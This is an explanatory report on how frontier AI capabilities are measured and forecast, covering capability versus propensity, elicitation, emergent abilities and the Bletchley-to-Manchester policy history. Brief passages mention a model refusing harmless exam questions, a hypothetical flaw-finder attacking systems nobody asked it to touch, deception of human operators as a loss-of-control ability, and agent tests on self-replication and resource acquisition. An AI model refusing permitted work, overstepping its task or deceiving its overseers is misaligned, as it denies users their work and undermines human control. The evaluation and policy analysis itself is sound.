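# Understanding what frontier AI systems can do in order to manage their risks

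## What does it mean to know everything an AI model can do?

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The definition then covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and in late 2026 it covers models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 series. A single model can write software, translate between languages, answer questions about a photograph and solve graduate-level physics problems. Some abilities could also contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Researchers call these dangerous capabilities.

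A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding how to regulate it, wants to know what the model can do. People can learn what most machines can do from their design documents, but this doesn't work for a frontier model because of how developers make it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives text and predicts each next word. Its first guesses are random. After each mistake, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining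 takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then train further. They may train it on chosen examples from one field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Much of the recent progress has come from this later training and from letting models use more computing power to write out intermediate steps of reasoning before they answer. Developers also build software around the model, such as a scaffold that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps.

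An AI model's skills, such as translating Portuguese or spotting a bug, form in its weights during training. Developers choose the data, the structure of the network and the rewards, but they don't write instructions for each skill. According to the UK paper, developers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next word will fall as they add data and computing power. They cannot reliably predict which skills will come with that improvement, so they have to test for them afterwards.

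In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

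### Capability, propensity and harm

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some stated set of conditions. For example, a model may be able to find a security flaw in a piece of software when it is given the source code and told to look for one. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do when left to its ordinary behaviour. If the same model is asked to tidy up the comments in the code, it will hardly ever look for flaws. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

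Finding a flaw leads to *harm* only if someone turns it into an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, and then uses the exploit on a machine whose owner has not fixed the problem. The research group Epoch AI treats exploit development as a separate capability from finding the flaw. The ability to find flaws also makes software safer when the finder reports them to the people who maintain it. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw, for example, and the maintainers patched it.

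Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. It always rises with ability, approaching 1.

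Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success by multiplying two curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the two limits. They use risk aversion as an example. Of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the second option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, and both do worse on average. The team then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

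The flaw-finding model's inclination to probe also matters. If it is too weak, the model will miss things in a security audit, but if it is too strong, then in a routine clean-up job the model may start attacking systems that nobody asked it to touch.

How much a model's propensity matters to a judgement of risk depends on whether the intention to do harm comes from the user or the model. If a criminal asks a model to find flaws, the fact that it rarely looks for them unasked offers no protection. The risk depends on whether the model can find them and whether anything stops it from complying. If the worry is that a model will do damage on its own initiative, its propensity matters as much as its capability. In both cases, low propensity is not evidence of low capability, although an observer who sees only everyday use will easily mistake one for the other.

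### Capability claims come with conditions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". Those conditions are part of the finding, which leaves open what the model would do without them.

A model's score can change greatly with how much computing it uses and how many attempts it gets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a small and fast model from Google, got 55% right on a single try when it answered without reasoning first, and 84% when it reasoned at length. With four tries at each question, and credit if any one of them succeeded, the figures rose to 71% and 91%. The model's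 weights were the same throughout, so all four figures are defensible measures of how well it does on this test.

The wording of a request also affects how well a model performs. The UK paper cited a finding that telling a model to think "step by step" significantly improved its results in mathematics and logic. Tools such as a web browser or a command line can add abilities that the model lacks on its own.

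What users can get a model to do also depends on its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The general public got Fable 5, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions that touched certain sensitive topics. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on hacking would partly have measured Opus 4.8. The November 2026 successors are also one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A claim about what "the model" can do therefore has to state whether the safeguards were on.

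Because of these conditions, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model finds the flaw once without being given the answer, it can find the flaw. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it fails with that prompt, those tools and that much effort. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers infer competence from the performance they observe.

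*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argued that the field had no rigorous notion of capability and proposed some candidates. One is f|A ≈ g, which means that over the set of inputs A, the model f behaves much like a function g that performs the skill. For the flaw-finder, g would be "point to the faulty line" and A might be short programs in the language C. Anyone using this definition has to specify A, and a capability can be robust on one set of inputs and patchy on another. A second candidate counts a capability as present if any part of the network can perform the computation, even if that part is never active in use. On that definition, a model could have a capability that no test has ever shown, so saying that a capability is completely absent is a very strong claim.

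### What "full" can mean

Nobody can write a complete list of a model's abilities, because there is no natural point at which to stop dividing tasks into narrower ones. Finding software flaws, for example, can be divided by programming language, type of flaw and program size, and each of those parts can be divided again. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 sub-skills, but it defines each domain only by its main target and does not try to cover everything in it. The list also grows with the conditions in which a model is used, because a scaffold that somebody writes next year will create conditions in which nobody has yet tested the model.

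Evaluators can pursue the narrower goal of finding the highest performance they can reach in a named risk area with a stated amount of effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities" and relates the effort to the malicious actors of concern, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. A limit measured for an amateur using a chat window may therefore be too low for an intelligence service.

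For the flaw-finder, such a finding might be, with invented numbers, that a skilled team with one month, a command line, a thousand tries per program and no safeguards got the model to find a serious flaw in a fifth of the programs. Another team can check that result and may get a higher success rate. Developers who have promised stronger precautions at a certain level of ability need findings in this form, because otherwise no one can tell whether a model has reached that level. The finding is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, and it covers only the dangers somebody thought to name.

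### Ceiling and floor

A model's ceiling is the highest performance it can reach, and its floor is the level it reaches reliably. The two can differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which a team at Google published in November 2026, tests AI models on questions that most people can answer. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions modelled on the silly AI mistakes that people share on social media. They kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong, and required that at least three of four people solve the original version of each. The exam has 136 original questions, each with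 three close variants that change names or layout.

On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then measured consistency by counting a question as correct only if a model answered all four versions of it correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, from 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra down to 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 19%, although at least one of its 16 answers was right for almost every question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few of these harmless questions, which lowered its score by about four points.

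Part of the drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that is right 99% of the time, with random errors, would manage that only 85% of the time. But the errors are not random. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so random errors would give it about 70% on the strict measure, but it scores 92%. Its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, and allowing it four tries instead of one raised its score by only a tenth of a point. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying capability. That reading is generous, since it credits a model with a whole family if it solves any one version once. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on every run, and those look more like gaps in ability than occasional lapses.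 Most of these gaps are visual. Errors in perceiving an image account for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning barely helps with them.

The questions were meant to trip models up, so the 86% figure does not estimate reliability in everyday use. People did not take the sixteen-fold test, but individual human raters scored 91% on one attempt at the original questions.

Misuse risk depends mostly on a model's best performance, because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep only what works. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give an 87% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can tell which one worked because the target program crashes. The failed attempts use only a little computing time. If the model always fails on that kind of flaw, however, more attempts won't help. Accident risk depends mostly on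 the model's worst performance, because in ordinary use people rely on every run. A hospital that uses the same model to check software before installing it gains little from the model's best runs if another run misses a flaw that lets an intruder in.

There are exceptions on both sides. Some attackers also need reliability, because a clumsy intrusion alerts the defenders, and someone trying to make a biological weapon may have no easy way to tell a correct protocol from a wrong one. And a model has to be fairly capable before its mistakes can do much damage. For example, it has to be able to operate a network before it can bring one down by accident.

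## Why did governments say that capabilities must be understood first?

The argument that governments need to understand what frontier AI models can do before they can manage the risks comes largely from documents from the fortnight around the first international summit on frontier AI safety. The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and about 150 ministers, company heads, academics and campaigners attended. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then among the strongest models in the world.

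### The Declaration and the discussion paper

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties.

The signatories saw two main ways in which frontier models could do serious damage. People could misuse them on purpose, or the models could behave in ways their makers did not intend. The signatories wrote that both problems arise in part because the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This is only part of the cause, because a criminal can also do harm with a model whose abilities everyone understands.

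The countries' joint agenda had two tasks. The first was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it current as capabilities grow. The second was to develop national policies "in light of such risks", including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more openness from developers. The policies depend on that understanding, but the countries did not agree to delay them until it was complete.

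*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published a week before the summit, said that the capabilities of the best models "may be greater than we have been able to assess". Researchers and users often found surprising abilities that testing before release had missed. Anyone with access to a model could also add to its abilities after release by giving it better tools or a little more training, which takes far less computing power than pretraining. A developer's assessment at release could therefore be wrong, and even an accurate one could be out of date a few months later.

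The paper has limits as evidence. It does not estimate how often tests miss something important, and it deliberately concentrates on evidence for risks. It acknowledges that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and states that it is not a statement of government policy.

### What the roundtables added

Participants spent much of the first day in eight roundtables. The UK published the chairs' summaries as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It published them as the summit's host rather than as government policy, so they are a non-binding record of the discussion.

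Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the discussion on unpredictable advances. Its participants noted that current abilities were far beyond what many people had predicted a few years earlier, and thought the surprises would very likely continue. They added that users can connect a model to many other systems, in too many combinations for anyone to anticipate all the results before release. The group wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, and said that potential benefits were no reason to skip or rush the tests.

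The group on misuse, led by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister for innovation, said that models at the level of GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The participants expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. They said that people were only beginning to understand how the models worked, what risks they posed, and "therefore how to develop adequate safeguards". The group still called for decisive global action straight away.

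Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, chaired the session on national policy. Her group wanted a deeper understanding of frontier capabilities and of how people were applying AI in different fields, but it wanted this to support regulation that would proceed alongside innovation. It said governance had to be rapid. The session on international priorities, chaired by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, listed three aims for the next 12 months. The first was a shared understanding of frontier capabilities and their risks, followed by coordinated safety research and testing, and then a more even spread of AI's benefits.

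The roundtables thus agreed widely that governments knew too little. They were much less united on whether governments should wait until they knew more.

### The safety-testing statement

On the second day, a smaller group planned how to gain this knowledge. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the UK as chair, lists the European Union and ten countries as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The ten companies that took part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

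China had signed the Declaration the day before but was not in this group. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, described the testing partners as "like-minded governments and AI companies". Testing requires more trust than a declaration, since a government that evaluates a model for national-security risks may learn things it would not tell a rival.

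The participants wanted to test the next generation of models for potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that could threaten national security or public safety or seriously harm society. They said that models should be tested both before and after deployment. Testing before deployment lets a developer hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards. Testing afterwards can find the abilities the discussion paper had warned about, which appear only when people use the model in new ways or connect it to new tools.

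The statement was worded cautiously. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", to share results where safe, and to develop common standards "in due course". The statement did not oblige companies to submit models or to delay a release if a test went badly. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the outcome more boldly, reporting that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

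### The argument step by step

No single Bletchley document sets out the whole argument. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper in which the UK government told Parliament about the new body that would do its testing, comes closest. Together, this paper, the Declaration, the roundtable summaries and Sunak's speeches make an argument in five steps.

1. Nobody fully knows what frontier models can do. The signatories of the Declaration stated this. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the summit, Sunak added that even the developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of".
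2. Some of the abilities that nobody has found may be dangerous. The UK government stated this too, in its paper on the institute. It warned that abilities relevant to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, "may emerge unexpectedly".
3. A model's risks depend on its abilities, so as long as some abilities are unknown, some of the risk is unknown. The signatories of the Declaration stated this, with the qualification "in part".
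4. People who choose precautions without knowing the risks will probably aim them badly. They will leave gaps where the model is more able than they thought, and impose needless limits where it is less able. The texts mostly imply this step. Champagne's group tied adequate safeguards to understanding, and the UK government tied effective policy to it, but neither described the two opposite mistakes.
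5. Governments should therefore learn more about capabilities before they settle on binding rules. Only the UK government stated this conclusion, and it did so for itself. It called better understanding "the first step", which would then inform its regulation of AI.

In its paper to Parliament, the UK government wrote that governments needed to understand the technology "better than they do today". It did not say that this understanding had to be complete, and it conceded that evaluations might never fully establish the limits of a model's capabilities. Sunak went a little further when he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He was probably arguing against haste, since he had just said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Taken literally, a requirement for full understanding would rule out legislation for good, because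 no one can list everything a general-purpose model can do.

Step 5 also does not follow from the other four. If nobody knows what a model can do, a government can delay either the rules or the model, and some people at Bletchley preferred to delay the model. The roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, thought that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable while safety work continued. The scientists' roundtable, led by the UK's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, wanted the burden of proof to remain with the companies that sell AI. The Chair's Summary also records a suggestion that governments might in some circumstances presume models dangerous until proved safe. The participants left that idea for later summits.

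The choice between the two kinds of delay also depends on which mistake one thinks would do more harm. Sunak's premise was that the UK would always have "a presumption to encourage" innovation. People who start from a different presumption can accept everything in the Bletchley texts about unknown abilities and still want strict rules at once. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed how much was unknown, arguing in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that researchers already understood a good deal about AI and its harms.

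### Four separate reasons

The governments gave several reasons for wanting to know more about capabilities, but tended not to distinguish between them. The reasons differ in who needs the knowledge, how much they need, and how soon they need it.

**Aiming safeguards** is the reason behind step 4. Suppose a developer believes that its model can help amateurs write fraudulent emails but cannot find serious software flaws, so it builds filters only against the emails. If the model can find the flaws, those filters do nothing about the greater danger. If the developer instead blocks every question about security because it is unsure, it also turns away engineers who want to repair their own software. To avoid both mistakes, the developer needs to know in detail what the model can do and what kind of user can draw those abilities out. This reason applies whether the knowledge comes from the company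 or from a government.

Sunak's best-known argument was for independent checking. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which had an incentive to build the best models fastest, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK government explained that such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, judging whether a chatbot's advice on a weapon is any good requires knowing how the weapon works, and states keep much of that knowledge secret.

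This argument would hold even if a company understood its own model perfectly, because outsiders would still have to take its word. Sunak offered no evidence that companies had concealed dangerous results, but his argument did not depend on any because, as his government pointed out, nobody outside the companies could verify most of their evaluations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed at the time that governments' ability to measure and monitor models was critical to managing the risks. Sunak repeated the argument in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that checking the companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions".

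Sunak said before the summit that countries did not have a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. A government that thinks a danger is imaginary will not accept burdensome limits to avert it, especially if it suspects its rivals of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The states concerned therefore need to share an understanding of the risks, but that understanding can be far from complete.

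Sunak modelled his proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up to establish an international scientific consensus. His proposal became the *International AI Safety Report*. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government announced that 29 countries (the 28 signatories of the Declaration plus Mexico) and the European Union supported it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would lead the writing, with advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries. The report would summarise existing research on capabilities and risks, without producing new material or recommending policies. Excluding policy recommendations probably helped to keep the support of so many governments, since a government can accept a finding about what models do without committing itself to any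 particular law.

The case for understanding a model's capabilities before release is strongest for models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct some mistakes after release by monitoring how people use it, adding safeguards, or switching it off when somebody discovers a dangerous ability. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people hold copies, and Yi Zeng's group noted that nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The UK government added in the discussion paper that other people could cheaply train such a model further to improve its abilities or remove its safety features.

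The developer of an open model can act on test results only before release, so the tests need to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. The participants did not conclude that developers should keep all models closed. The UK government called open release essential for innovation and wider research, including safety research, and Yi Zeng's group asked for an open discussion of the balance.

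### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and the UK held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agenda that the UK government announced in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* still included the capabilities of the most advanced models, alongside innovation and the fair distribution of AI's benefits. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders call for more cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity.

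The wish to understand capabilities appeared again in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its signatories were the same ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley, and they cited that statement when they promised to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety. A larger group of 27 countries and the European Union, which did not include China, signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

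France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, under the themes of people, planet and progress. The word "safety" had dropped out of the summits' names, and the hosts gave more attention to investment, access and development. This was partly because many more countries hope to use frontier AI than can build it, and for those countries cataloguing its dangers is only one of several concerns.

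Work to find out what models can do continued outside the main declarations. According to a letter to Parliament from DSIT, the British department for science and technology, Bengio's team published an interim report for discussion at Seoul and the first full report ahead of Paris. A second edition followed before New Delhi. The government institutes kept testing models, and ministers continued to admit how much they did not know. Kyle, the UK's technology secretary at the time, wrote to Parliament in 2025 that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks", this time referring to dangers from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. He wrote that the country could not ignore these risks despite this uncertainty.

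### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The UK holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

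- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Calls for openness from developers and for independent checks both go back to the 2023 Bletchley summit. At that time, the UK government put better understanding first and left the rules for later. In 2026 it started with the requirement that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and treated disclosure and checks as ways to meet it.

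Burnham based the warning on a letter from the directors of AISI, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. At Bletchley, the main fear had been that a model might have undiscovered abilities. Testing does less to address the directors' fear, because evaluators could measure every new model accurately and still find abilities that nobody yet knows how to control.

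The compact has no agreed text. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at their summit in November 2027, although he told the MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its position has since changed. In *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), ABC News contrasted Burnham's appeal with a September post in which President Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

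## Why do models have abilities that their developers have not found?

Developers want to predict a model's abilities before they train it, so that they can prepare safeguards in time. After training, they need to find out which abilities it has. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Even perfect forecasts of a hundred named skills would not reveal a skill that nobody had thought to name, and a developer that had found every ability of its current model might still be unable to predict what the next model could do.

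### Forecasting from scale

Developers can forecast how a model's average error in predicting text, called the training loss, will fall as they use more computing power, more data and a larger network. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes these relationships as power laws. In its simplest form, the law for computing power is

L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about 11%. The UK government noted in its discussion paper for Bletchley that the trend had held over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a model that would cost a hundred times as much to train.

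The curve is much less informative about particular skills. The loss is an average over every word in a huge, varied body of text, and one skill may affect very few of those words. Suppose one word in a million is the answer to a long multiplication. A model could go from getting all of these answers wrong to getting them all right, and the average would hardly move, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the change.

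Average scores across many tests also improve fairly predictably with scale, probably because unexpectedly high scores on some tests offset unexpectedly low scores on others. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict. The UK government gave the example of calculus questions, on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored below most people and GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median. Single tasks matter most for judging risk. A government worried about biological weapons gains little from knowing that the next model will do 5% better on average across a hundred subjects.

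A loss forecast also covers only pretraining, so a developer could predict the base model's loss exactly and still misjudge what the model can do after later training.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On many tests, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size, and far better beyond it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities and wrote that there were few compelling explanations for them. If abilities do appear this way, tests on small models can't show what a larger one will do.

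In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (May 2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in reply that the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, and such a score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to complete it. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

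| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving the accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% raises the pass rate by only 11 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% raises it by almost 50. A plot of the pass rate alone therefore shows an ability appearing suddenly, even though a plot of the same models' accuracy per step shows no jump.

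Small tests exaggerate these apparent jumps in ability. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one ten-step task in a thousand. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has a 91% chance of completing none, so researchers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability. With 10,000 tasks, they could expect about ten successes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the apparent jumps disappeared with larger tests as well as with smoother measures.

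This criticism matters more for forecasting than for safety. A ten-step attack on a computer network either succeeds or fails, so the network's owner cares about the pass rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 11% to 60% in one generation, the danger has grown quickly, even if the underlying progress was steady. A forecaster who measures accuracy per step can see the change coming while the pass rate is still near zero. But this requires choosing the task in advance, dividing it into steps and knowing the right answer to each, which is impossible for an ability nobody has thought of.

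The simple formula can also mislead because real errors are rarely independent and a model may get a chance to correct them. For example, software might detect every failed step and let the model retry it once. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, a model with 80% accuracy would get each step right 96% of the time, and its pass rate on the whole task would rise from 11% to 66%. A forecast made for the model alone would be badly wrong for the model with this software.

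Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, presents both the examples of sudden ability and the objection about measurement. *Emergence* adds that the scaling laws Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the smooth improvement are themselves unexplained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* leaves open whether further scaling will bring new emergent abilities or performance will flatten out. Developers cannot use either account to list the skills their next model will have.

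### Measuring what people can add to a finished model

A model's weights are fixed when training ends, but people can keep finding ways to get more out of them. A latent capability is an ability that the model already has, or that someone can give it with little effort, but that no test or user has yet brought out. Elicitation is the work of bringing out such abilities.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, called post-training enhancements, and tries to estimate how much they improve a model's abilities. The techniques were hard to compare because researchers had tested them on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark may represent a bigger or smaller advance than a ten-point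 gain on a general knowledge quiz.

To put the gains in one unit, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need computing power C′ to reach that score, then

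compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is a method for choosing among a model's candidate solutions to mathematics problems. People mark each step of many sample solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learns from these marks to judge new solutions. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points, compared with a judge trained only on whether the final answers were right. Without the method, a larger model trained with roughly 200 times more compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

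More often, Davidson and colleagues found a small model with the enhancement that beat a large model without it. The gain is then at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. The table shows some of the results and what each technique costs.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Running cost per answer, compared with before |
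|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | more than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Encouraging it to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other simple tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Running it in a scaffold that searches over possible actions | more than 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
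| Choosing the best of 100 candidate solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned-up scientific papers | more than 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | about 10% | unchanged |

### Where the extra ability comes from

The simplest change is to reword the request. Adding a few solved examples can make clear what kind of answer the user wants. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model write down intermediate results, which it can use in later steps. Neither technique changes the model's weights, and anyone who can type a question can use both.

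Tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers taught a fairly small language model to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The resulting system, Toolformer, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute.

Tools can also let a model act in the world. Another group connected GPT-4 to the web and to a robot that handles liquids. Given a short instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, the system looked up the chemistry, planned a procedure and wrote the code for the robot. A test of GPT-4 in a chat window could not have revealed this ability. The UK government pointed out that models can use new tools competently when given written instructions.

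A scaffold can organise many calls to the same model into one long piece of work. For example, LATS lets a model try an action, such as running code it has just written, and use the result to estimate how promising that approach is. LATS then directs the next attempts towards the most promising approaches. On a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with only a basic prompt, even though OpenAI had probably used about ten times more compute to train GPT-4.

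Scaffolds from the same period also had limits. One team tested four AI agents on skills related to copying themselves and acquiring resources. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a set of files for a password. None could do the harder ones, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, though they might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

People with access to a model's weights, or to a company's training service, can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Google researchers fine-tuned a model called PaLM on a collection of scientific papers they had prepared to keep the mathematical symbols that ordinary methods often strip out. A fine-tuned version with 8 billion weights then beat the original version with 540 billion on two hard sets of problems.

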